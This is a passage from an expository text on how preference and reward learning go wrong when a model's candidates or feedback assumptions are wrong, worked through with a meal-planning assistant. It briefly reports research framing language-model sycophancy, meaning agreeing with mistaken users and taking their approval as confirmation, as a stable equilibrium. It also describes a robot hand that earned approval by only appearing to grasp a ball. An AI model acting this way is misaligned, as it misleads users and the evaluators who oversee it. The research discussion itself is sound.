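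The assistant could try both menus at random, but it would have to do so often. Once it is nearly sure of "price", it would need to serve the healthy menu in more than a quarter of all weeks for the evidence to start favoring "health". It would then become certain of "health", which is also wrong but at least leads it to choose the better menu.

### Three patterns of evidence

Dai and colleagues call this first pattern *self-confirming*. In the example, the true average ratings determine whether it or one of two other patterns occurs. The healthy menu favours "health" if its true rating is above 0.5, since the rating is then closer to 1 than to 0. The same holds for the cheap menu and "price".

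| Pattern | True ratings (healthy, cheap) | Evidence from the healthy menu | Evidence from the cheap menu | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.30 nats for "health" | 0.10 nats for "price" | Certain of one model, with chance deciding which |
| Uniform dominance | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.30 nats for "health" | 0.20 nats for "health" | Certain of "health" |
| Self-defeating | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.10 nats for "price" | 0.30 nats for "health" | Never certain |

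In *uniform dominance*, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes. Early luck can delay the result but not change it.

In the *self-defeating* pattern, each model loses support when the assistant acts on it, because both menus disappoint the person. When the assistant favours "health", it serves the healthy menu and gets a rating of about 0.4, which is closer to what "price" predicts for that menu, so it switches to the cheap menu. That gets about 0.2, and the assistant shifts back towards "health". Its probabilities keep fluctuating however many ratings it receives.

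The assistant's beliefs have no long-run direction only if the evidence from the two menus balances, which happens when it serves the healthy menu 75 per cent of the time. The other menu, served the remaining 25 per cent of the time, is 0.2 points worse, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 points a week. In these examples, the learner that never becomes certain does less harm than the one in the self-confirming case, which becomes certain of "price" and loses 0.2 points every week.

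If both models recommend the same action, Thompson sampling always takes that action. The ratings then come from a fixed distribution, so Berk's theorem applies again.

These results don't depend much on Thompson sampling. According to Dai and colleagues, the pattern depends on how each model's predictions compare with reality, and this is true for any rule that uses the posterior and always gives both actions some chance of being chosen. A different rule changes how probable each final belief is or, if the learner never settles, how often it takes each action.

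### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In economics, *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) introduced a general description of the states in which such a learner can settle. In these states, called Berk–Nash equilibria, each decision-maker acts optimally given a belief, and that belief is the best fit among those the decision-maker considers possible. A better fit again means a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the divergence now depends on the decision-makers' actions, because those actions determine what they can observe.

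Both final states in the self-confirming example meet this definition. If the assistant is certain of "price", its best choice is the cheap menu, and ratings of that menu fit "price" better than "health". The same holds for "health" and the healthy menu. We therefore cannot tell from the definition alone which state the assistant will reach.

The word "self-confirming" can mislead here. In the older concept of a self-confirming equilibrium, people's beliefs are right about everything they observe and can be wrong only about what would happen if they acted differently. The assistant that is certain of "price" is wrong even about the menu it serves every week, for which it predicts a rating of 1 but gets 0.6 on average. It stays certain because "health" predicts 0, which is further from that average.

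Anyone who compares the predictions with the ratings can see this gap, but the learner does not make this comparison when it reasons. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes this point about Esponda and Pouzo's theory, in which only the outside analyst considers that the model might be wrong.

A small error in the model can also lead to a large error in belief. In Echenique and Li's theory, evaluators decide how closely to assess people, and people work harder when they are assessed more closely. If society overestimates a person's ability, their results are worse than expected, and society concludes that effort does little for them. Evaluators then assess them less closely, the person works less, and the results seem to confirm that their effort achieves even less than society thought. There may be several equilibria, and in some of them beliefs about effort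 are seriously wrong even when the original error about ability was small. If society instead underestimates ability, closer assessment partly offsets the error, and there is only one equilibrium.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply these ideas to language models. They suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A system that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with users, receives approval, and takes the approval as evidence that agreeing was correct. They report that experiments with six families of language models reproduced their predicted patterns. However, their theorem about long-run behaviour assumes a system that updates by Bayes' rule and acts optimally on its beliefs. The experiments show behaviour consistent with this theory, but they do not show that language models learn in this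 way.

### Learners that never settle

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack illustrate self-defeating beliefs with a seller who tries to learn how strongly demand responds to price. The seller assumes that this sensitivity is the same at all prices, but customers are insensitive at low prices and sensitive at high ones. At a low price, the seller concludes that customers hardly care about price and raises it. The seller then finds that they care a great deal and lowers it again. The economist Yaw Nyarko described this cycle in 1991.

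They then add a middle price at which both of the seller's models predict the same profit, so sales at that price cannot distinguish them. On the scale in their example, the true profit is −0.3 at the middle price and −1.3 at the other two. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price and stays undecided between the models. A sufficiently patient seller never chooses it, because learning which model is right seems worth the lost profit. Neither model is right, so the patient seller experiments forever and earns one unit less per period than the middle price would bring.

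More exploration therefore doesn't always help when a candidate is missing. It helps the assistant in the self-confirming example, where trying the healthy menu often enough leads to the better choice. The patient seller would do better to stop exploring, but can't discover this within the two models.

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the endless reversals need not lead a Bayesian seller to reject both models. Every series of sales has some probability under those models, so the reversals are surprising but never impossible. They add that their results can also describe what happens before a less strictly Bayesian seller tests the models and gives them up.

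A learner is probably less likely to fluctuate endlessly among all its candidate models when it has many of them. Dai and colleagues argue that, if the models are wrong in roughly similar ways, the conditions for the learner to keep considering all of them become stricter as their number grows. The learner is then more likely to eliminate most of them and either become certain of one or keep switching among a few.

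### Wrong models that do little harm

A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. In Roadworld, the learned weights were wrong but led to the same routes the simulated driver took. Similarly, if a person cares about animals but the assistant is certain they care about health, it will still choose the right menu as long as the healthiest one is also the kindest to animals.

Small errors in predicted rewards also cause only limited losses, much as in Abbeel and Ng's bound for missing features. If the assistant's predicted ratings are never off by more than 0.05, the person loses at most twice that, or 0.1 points a week.

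Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack also give a condition under which, in their setting, a learner with two models always converges, however patient it is. One model must be at least as close as the other to the true average reward of every action, which makes it a *uniform best explanation*. A model that is only slightly wrong usually meets this condition.

But even if a learner converges on the most accurate model available to it, it may not make the best available decision. Suppose the true ratings are 0.6 for the healthy menu and 0.9 for the cheap one. One model predicts 0.7 for the healthy menu and 0.6 for the cheap one, and another predicts 0 and 2. The first model is closer to the truth for both menus, so the learner becomes certain of it and serves the healthy menu every week, even though its true rating is 0.3 points lower. The second model would have recommended the cheap menu, despite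 its much less accurate predictions.

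## Errors in the assumed link between values and feedback

The meal-planning assistant's earlier errors came from a gap in its list of values, but it can also go wrong with a complete list. Suppose another user cares only about health, but orders in the evening, when they are hungry, and often gives in to temptation. In 20 choices between a healthier dish and a cheaper one, they pick the healthier dish 6 times. The assistant still assumes that people pick what they value most 90 per cent of the time, so the odds come to 9¹⁴ / 9⁶ = 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1, in favour of "price".

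Each candidate pairs a reward function with a feedback model. The assistant considered only two pairs, a careful person who values health and a careful person who values price. Suppose the designer adds a third, a person who values health but picks the healthier dish only 30 per cent of the time in the evening. The 20 answers are about 22 times as probable under this third pair as under the careful person who values price.

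But a fourth pair fits equally well. Somebody who values price and picks the cheaper dish 70 per cent of the time would give every answer with the same probability as the person who values health and gives in to temptation. No number of evening orders can distinguish the two, although the first probably wants cheap meals and the second probably wants help eating healthily.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

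In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They call the link between values and behaviour a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's biases and weaknesses as well as their skill. The learner has to split the person's policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

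Even if the learner already knows the policy π perfectly, and so has nothing more to gain from watching, it cannot rule out any reward function, because some planner connects each one to π. For example, one planner returns π whatever the reward function is. Whatever the learner then does, there is a reward function, compatible with the observed behaviour, under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

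Learners usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find three very short pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
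| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Whatever the person would not do |

Each pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No correct pair can be much shorter, since it has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it also has to describe people's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, influence what people will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture and give mostly qualitative reasons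 for it.

Another part of their argument does not need the conjecture. Take the true pair (p, R), reverse the reward function to −R, and define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so the new pair produces the same policy:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The same food choices could come from someone who likes healthy food and is fairly good at choosing it, or from someone who hates healthy food and is equally bad at avoiding it. The second description is only a few symbols longer than the first, so we cannot tell which is right by preferring the simpler one.

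All of this depends on the programming language, since a language could have a very short code for the true pair. But we could design such a language only if we already knew which pair is true.

### What modest assumptions restore

Hardly anyone would believe that a person who eats salad every day hates it, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot get this judgement from behaviour alone. It also depends on what they call *normative* assumptions, which specify which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the rest can be inferred from a few of them and enough data.

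If β cannot be negative, the Boltzmann model makes one such assumption, that nobody picks a worse option more often than a better one. This rules out a person who hates salad but usually picks it, but it also rules out a person who gives in to temptation every evening even though resisting would be better by their own values.

A weaker assumption would be that people follow their values when they plan ahead, but not necessarily when they are hungry. Under this assumption, if the person picks the healthier dish 18 times out of 20 when planning the week on Sunday, the assistant can conclude that they value health and that their evening orders are lapses. This conclusion depends on the assumption, because a designer who thought that people know best what they want when they are about to eat would conclude the opposite from the same 40 choices.

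Allowing for several feedback models also requires more answers. With 1,024 reward functions and 16 feedback models, there are 16,384 pairs, and identifying one takes 14 bits, compared with 10 for the reward function alone. If each answer carries 0.53 bits, the minimum rises from 19 answers to 27. This modest increase applies only if the pairs predict different answers. The assistant needs a different kind of evidence to distinguish pairs that predict the same answers, such as the last two in the evening example.

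Researchers have tried both to learn feedback models from data and to improve them by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two studies. In 2019, Shah and others learned the feedback model and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. In 2021, Chan and others ran experiments with many models from psychology and found that a wrong feedback model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

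### When several reward functions fit all the feedback

Even with the right feedback model, more than one reward function may fit all the feedback a person could ever give. This is called *partial identifiability*. The Roadworld driver was an example, since the true and learned weights led to the same routes.

Whether an error in the assumed link matters depends on how the system will use the learned reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two standards for when two reward functions are equivalent. The looser standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a system that can always carry out an optimal policy. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the system may have to choose among suboptimal policies.

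They prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when we can turn one into the other by three kinds of change. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps.

For example, suppose a person can either eat out, or shop today and cook tomorrow, and that a reward tomorrow counts for 0.8 times as much as one today. If we raise the reward for shopping by 8 and lower the reward for cooking by 10, the value of shopping and then cooking changes by 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. The person has no reason to act differently, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether we made this change.

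If the Boltzmann model is correct, it leaves only harmless ambiguity of this kind. But if people always choose the best option, their behaviour does not reveal how they would rank the others. Mistakes are therefore useful if the learner models their frequency correctly. For example, a person who sometimes picks their second-favourite dish but hardly ever their third shows which of those two they prefer.

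### How much error a feedback model tolerates

The cooking example works only if the learner has the right discount factor, the number by which it multiplies tomorrow's rewards. If the learner assumes 0.8 but the real factor is 0.9, the same change lowers the value of cooking at home by 1 point, since 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. A change ten times as large lowers it by 10 points, which could make someone who prefers cooking seem to prefer eating out. The learner still treats all these versions as equivalent and may choose any of them.

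Skalse and Abate (2024) generalise this example in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They define a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. When the distance is small, a system that acts on one reward function cannot lose much reward under the other, relative to the difference between the best and worst possible policies.

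A feedback model tolerates an error if the learned reward function is guaranteed to stay close to the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves like someone who fits the model perfectly but has a slightly different reward function.

A wrong β meets this condition, because it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies. However, this result applies to a learner that has unlimited feedback and can adjust the size of the rewards. The assistant with two fixed candidates cannot adjust their size. If people make mistakes 30 per cent of the time and the assistant assumes 10 per cent, it will usually still favour the right candidate, but with more confidence than the answers justify.

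Other errors are much worse. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward function may be no closer to the truth than an unrelated one. The same is true if the learner is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they lead to the same behaviour. But if the learner assumes that the floor is not slippery, moving right earns 1 point under the first function and loses 1 under the second.

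Small errors in the observed behaviour can have even larger effects. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person choosing between two dishes picks the first 50.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 points more than the second, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 points less. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny error in behaviour can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to the true one.

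Skalse and Abate conclude that these results are a serious challenge for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. But the results describe the worst case, and one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. Many of the counterexamples look contrived, such as a large reward for shopping that is cancelled out by an equally large penalty for cooking. A restricted hypothesis space may exclude them. For example, an assistant that scores meals only by health and price cannot represent a special reward for shopping. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restriction could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the restricted set still contains the true reward function. Restricting the hypotheses can therefore reduce the risk from a wrong feedback model, but it increases the risk of leaving out the person's values.

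### When a better model guarantees a better answer

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also find that small biases in the feedback model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary designs them. But their conclusion is more hopeful, because under further assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the feedback model, so improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward.

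The main assumption is *strong log-concavity*. This means that the log-probability of the feedback, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The curve then has a single peak, and a small change in the feedback can move that peak only slightly.

The same bias causes a larger error in the inferred rewards when a person's choices are almost certain, because the Bradley–Terry curve is flatter there. If a person choosing between two dishes picks one a fraction p of the time, the learner uses the Bradley–Terry formula to infer that β times the difference in reward is ln[p / (1 − p)]. If a bias raises p from 60 to 62 per cent, this figure rises by 0.08, from 0.41 to 0.49. If it raises p from 97 to 99 per cent, the figure rises by 1.12, from 3.48 to 4.60, which is an error 13 times as large.

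Hong and colleagues tested the theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data, and report that the results supported it.

Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity is common. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. If a bias lowers p from 51 to 49 per cent, the inferred figure changes by only 0.08, which is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure but a complete reversal by Skalse and Abate's.

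The two scales are useful for different purposes. Reversing a near tie does almost no harm if the assistant also decides about dishes that matter far more to the person. If it decides only between these two dishes, it makes the wrong choice every time, though the person still loses very little each time. For a system that makes many decisions of different importance, the ordinary distance is often more useful, as long as the system is not comparing options unlike any in its feedback.

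### Options the person never considered

A feedback model also needs to specify what the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

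If a person picks something outside the robot's list of options, the robot can easily detect that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied errors that this check would miss. They simulated people demonstrating routes through grids containing lava, with 24 trials for each kind of error. The table gives the average regret relative to a robot that knew the real options. A negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

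| The robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The first two figures mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list.

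The last kind of error is far worse than the others, although its median regret was still zero. A few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, raised the average. These cases can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a canteen has only a burger, with a health score of 2, and fried chicken, with a score of 1. A person who values health picks the burger. The assistant starts with even odds that this person likes healthy food (a weight of 1 on health) or dislikes it (a weight of −1), and uses a β of 1.

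If the learner uses the real options, the person's choice of the burger gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that they like healthy food. If it instead uses a mistaken list of the burger, a soup with a score of 4 and a salad with a score of 5, the same choice gives odds of 24 to 1 that they dislike healthy food. Adding the fried chicken to the mistaken list reduces those odds to 7.4 to 1, because the burger is no longer the least healthy option.

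Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list, which is more likely to contain whatever the person rejected. But this is not always enough. In the peanut example, the shopper considered only one packet, so there was no rejected packet to add, and the longer list itself caused the error. The lists in the experiments were also chosen at random, so the results are little evidence of which errors real people cause. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot's model of them included other routes too, and the regret was 0.666.

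The assistant could treat the list of dishes the person notices as unknown instead of assuming one, but that list may change with every question. The assistant would then have to infer a new list each time, whereas it can learn a bias once. For example, say the person picks the dish they prefer 90 per cent of the time when they notice both of two dishes, but half the time they notice only one, chosen at random, and take it. They will then pick the dish they prefer only 70 per cent of the time overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7). Each answer carries at most 0.12 bits instead of 0.53, so identifying one of 1,024 reward functions takes at least 85 answers instead of 19. It may be easier to ask people which dishes they saw. Freedman and colleagues likewise suggest that robots could check their lists with the person.

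### What the evaluator believed

People can also be wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. A learner that assumes they saw the scene correctly infers that they want the hand in front of the ball.

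If the learner knew what the evaluators believed, it could credit their approval to grasping instead. In earlier work from 2024, Lang and others modelled a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, and showed in theoretical examples that this can help. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people think in this way. They describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each one is present:

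feedback = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (how much the person likes the feature)

Suppose the assistant now has a feature for animal welfare, and the person who cares about animals rates two omelettes. Both have a health score of 1 and contain eggs from caged hens. The person gives the first 5 points, believing its eggs are free-range, and gives the second 2 points, knowing its eggs are from caged hens. If the assistant uses the omelettes' actual features, which are identical, it can only treat the difference in ratings as noise. If it uses the person's beliefs, it can infer from the second rating that health is worth 2 points, and from the first that animal welfare is worth another 3.

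This works because the person's beliefs about the two omelettes differed. If they had thought that both were free-range, the ratings would have shown only that health and welfare are together worth 5 points. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. A model is complete if the person's beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

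The method requires knowing what the person believes, but nobody has a full list of the features people use. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *belief model covering*. A model covers the true one if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows, even if it uses different features. For example, a linear map may translate the model's features into the person's in a way that also fits the person's beliefs. A complete covering model can replace the true one. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which probably contain most of the concepts people use. The proposal is theoretical, and they present it as a starting point for experiments.

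A model with more features is more likely to cover the person's beliefs, but it needs more feedback to be complete. Two ratings were enough for two features. If the assistant instead used as features the 4,096 numbers that LoRe takes from an existing reward model, and these varied independently, it would need at least 4,096 ratings even if people made no mistakes. Lang and Forré's example of a complete covering model relies on a further restriction. The person ignores certain symmetries, and the model includes only reward functions that ignore them too.

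## Detecting that no candidate is right

After twenty answers, the meal-planning assistant is almost certain of "health" because "health" explains the answers much better than "price" does. This comparison measures only *relative fit*. To judge *absolute fit*, which is how well "health" explains the answers on its own, the assistant has to compare the person's choices with what "health" predicts.

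### Counting mismatches

"Health" predicts about 18 matches in 20, but only 13 occur. If "health" is true, the probability of this result is about 0.002. Suppose the designer decided beforehand to reject any candidate whose mismatches have a probability below 0.01. The assistant then rejects "health" despite its posterior probability of almost one. It also rejects "price", which fits even worse, so it has no candidate left.

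This is a simple case of a *posterior predictive check*. In general, the learner draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates a person with those values answering the same questions, and summarizes the simulated answers, for example by the number of mismatches. It repeats this thousands of times and calculates the fraction of simulations whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one. For the assistant, nearly every draw is "health", so the result is again about 0.002.

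A check like this can miss a wrong candidate when there are few answers. With 20 questions and a threshold of 0.01, the assistant rejects "health" after seven or more slips. If each answer has a 35 per cent chance of going against "health", the assistant rejects it only 58 per cent of the time. With 40 questions, rejection takes ten or more slips and happens 94 per cent of the time.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice of summary. If the assistant's records show which meals are kinder to animals, it can count how often the person picked those, even though its reward functions ignore this. Under "health", the expected count is 12.4 out of 20. The person picked the kinder meal all 20 times, which has a probability of about 1 in 39 million under "health". This is far stronger evidence than the seven slips, but somebody has to think of the summary first. Trying many summaries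 also makes false alarms more likely. With 100 independent summaries and a threshold of 0.01 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent even if a candidate is correct.

### Held-out answers and more flexible models

A posterior predictive check uses the same answers twice, once to choose the candidate and once to test it. This hardly matters with two fixed candidates. But a learner with many adjustable weights can fit them to noise in the answers, and the check then too often fails to detect that no candidate is right. The usual remedy is to hold out some answers, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the held-out ones.

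One common score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. If the person goes on choosing the healthier meal 65 per cent of the time, "health" scores 0.87. This is worse than a coin toss because "health" gives the less healthy meal a probability of only 10 per cent, so each time the person picks it, that answer scores 2.3. A model that always gives the healthier meal a probability of 65 per cent scores 0.65, and one that gives the kinder meal a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.11.

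If making one part of the model more flexible lets it predict the held-out answers much better than every candidate does, the candidates are missing something in that part. To test the features, we can keep the Bradley–Terry formula but give every dish its own score instead of calculating it from health and price. For the person who cares about animals, the meatless dishes would get high scores whatever their health and price. This test needs several comparisons for each dish, since the model has to learn every score separately.

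To test the feedback model, we can keep one score per option but relax the curve that turns differences in score into probabilities. An isotonic curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses a significance test to judge whether an isotonic model does better than the standard one on test data over 1,000 trials.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit some patterns of choice, whatever the scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that the formula's assumption may fail for real preference data, and works out when the formula can represent such data. One requirement is that log-odds add up. If people choose soup over curry 73 per cent of the time and curry over stew 73 per cent of the time, both log-odds are 1, so the log-odds for soup over stew must be 2, or 88 per cent.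 If the real figure is 60 per cent, no reward function can explain all three under this feedback model. But somebody who ranks dishes consistently by animal welfare would pass this test, because the test does not use the dishes' features.

### β as a measure of confidence

The rationality parameter β can also measure absolute fit. It normally describes how carefully a person chooses, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. In the paper's example, a small flying robot predicts where somebody will walk. While the person heads straight for a goal that is in the model, the estimate of β stays high and the predictions stay narrow. If the person steps around spilled coffee that is missing from the model, the estimate falls and the predictions spread out,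 so the robot gives the person more room. The method needed only about ten possible values of β, so the calculation was fast enough to run during flight.

Bobu and colleagues apply the idea to learning what people want. Their learner has a joint posterior, which gives a probability to every combination of weights θ and confidence β:

P(θ, β | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

Suppose the assistant considers five levels of β for each of its two candidates. Since the reward difference is the same in every question, each level corresponds to a fixed chance that the person picks what the candidate predicts. Starting from equal probabilities for all ten combinations, the twenty answers give these results:

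| Chance of a match | β × difference in reward | "Health" | "Price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 9.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 29.9% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 30.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 13.4% |

The total probability of "health" is now 84 per cent instead of 99.9998 per cent. More importantly, the posterior probability that the person cares about health and chooses carefully is close to zero. The combination of "health" and a 90 per cent match has a probability of 0.4 per cent, but it would have been 63 per cent if the person had picked the healthier meal 18 times.

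A low β is a warning only because Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector. Otherwise, a candidate that fits perfectly could have a low β just because its weights were large.

Under their warning rule, the robot finds the most probable β for each candidate and gives a warning if all of these values are below a threshold. In the table, the most probable β is 0.41 for "health" and 0 for "price", so a threshold of 1 would trigger the warning. The threshold has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues recommend setting it with the help of a few simulated demonstrations.

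How a robot should respond when no candidate is right depends on the task. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that the robot should stop and ask if a misunderstanding could be critical, but could ignore the input if it is doing a familiar task and only adjusting to people's preferences. The robot can also learn less from input it cannot explain. This happens automatically when it averages over β, because at β = 0 every candidate gives the feedback the same probability, so the feedback leaves their odds unchanged.

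Fitting β does not remove false certainty by itself. If the assistant simply sets the chance of a match to 65 per cent for both candidates, the odds for "health" after twenty answers fall from 531,441 to 1 to

(0.65 / 0.35)⁶ ≈ 41 to 1

The assistant still favours "health". If the person keeps answering in the same way, the odds rise to about 116 million to 1 after 100 answers. But β stays low, so the learner needs a rule that responds to a low β.

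### Demonstrations with a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues tested the joint posterior on demonstrations by 12 people. Each person guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's reward functions had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from the laptop. The researchers gave each feature a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 and scaled each set of weights to length one, which left 19 distinct candidates. They combined these with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. To calculate how probable each demonstration was, they compared it with 1,500 other movements the arm could have made.

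The researchers told people what to pay attention to, so they knew whether the robot had the right feature.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Demonstrations taken singly | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 gave high confidence in the correct candidate | Correct candidate, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every candidate | Even more probability on the lowest β |
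| The same, from another starting position | No | Some gave high confidence in "avoid the laptop", others low β throughout | Low β, but somewhat higher for "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner in the example shown | Correct candidate, fairly high β |

In the first case, the peak was at β = 100 after one good demonstration, but the combined estimate from all 12 was about 1 because two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop. The robot was still more certain of the correct weights after all 12 than after one. A lower β can therefore accompany a more certain and correct conclusion, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

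The second and third cases show how much detection depends on the situation. In both, people had the same aim and the robot lacked the same feature. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. For one of these paths, the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person was worried about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around themselves and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly found that none of its candidates explained their paths.

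The fourth case went wrong in the opposite direction. The robot scored closeness to the table at every point along the path, so its ideal movement lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because this felt more natural. A single demonstration therefore looked poor, even though people cared about closeness to the table and the robot had that feature. Twelve demonstrations were enough to identify the right weights.

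### Corrections by pushing

When somebody pushes a moving arm, the robot has to respond almost immediately, and calculating the full joint posterior takes too long. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was. They assume that people first decide how to change the features and then choose the push that does so with the least effort. If a much smaller push would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else. In the later version of the formula,

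β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push and u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort.

Suppose the only known feature is the cup's height. A person pushes the arm with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways, so the squared size of the push is 25. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 9, so the difference is 16. If the person had pushed with 3 downwards and only 0.5 sideways, the difference would have been 0.25 and β̂ would have been 64 times as high.

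The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push. A robot that learns from corrections normally shifts its weights in the direction of the change the push produced. Bobu and colleagues multiply this shift by p, so the robot changes its weights less when its features are less likely to explain the push, and not at all when p is zero.

To see how β̂ behaves with real people, the researchers had 12 participants push the arm while it carried a cup. The participants tried to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup, and the robot did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards, the researchers recalculated β̂ for different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained under one set and unexplained under another. On average, β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017)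 than for unexplained ones, where it was close to zero. Unexplained pushes also changed the features the robot did know about, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions.

The two kinds of push differ on average, but their β̂ values seem to overlap considerably, so one push may not be enough to tell them apart. We calculate from the reported figures that whether the robot had the feature accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂ that other factors left unexplained. This is a crude measure, because β̂ varied widely among explained pushes. The 521 also reflects repeated measurements of 12 people, not hundreds of independent participants.

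### What changed when the robot learned less

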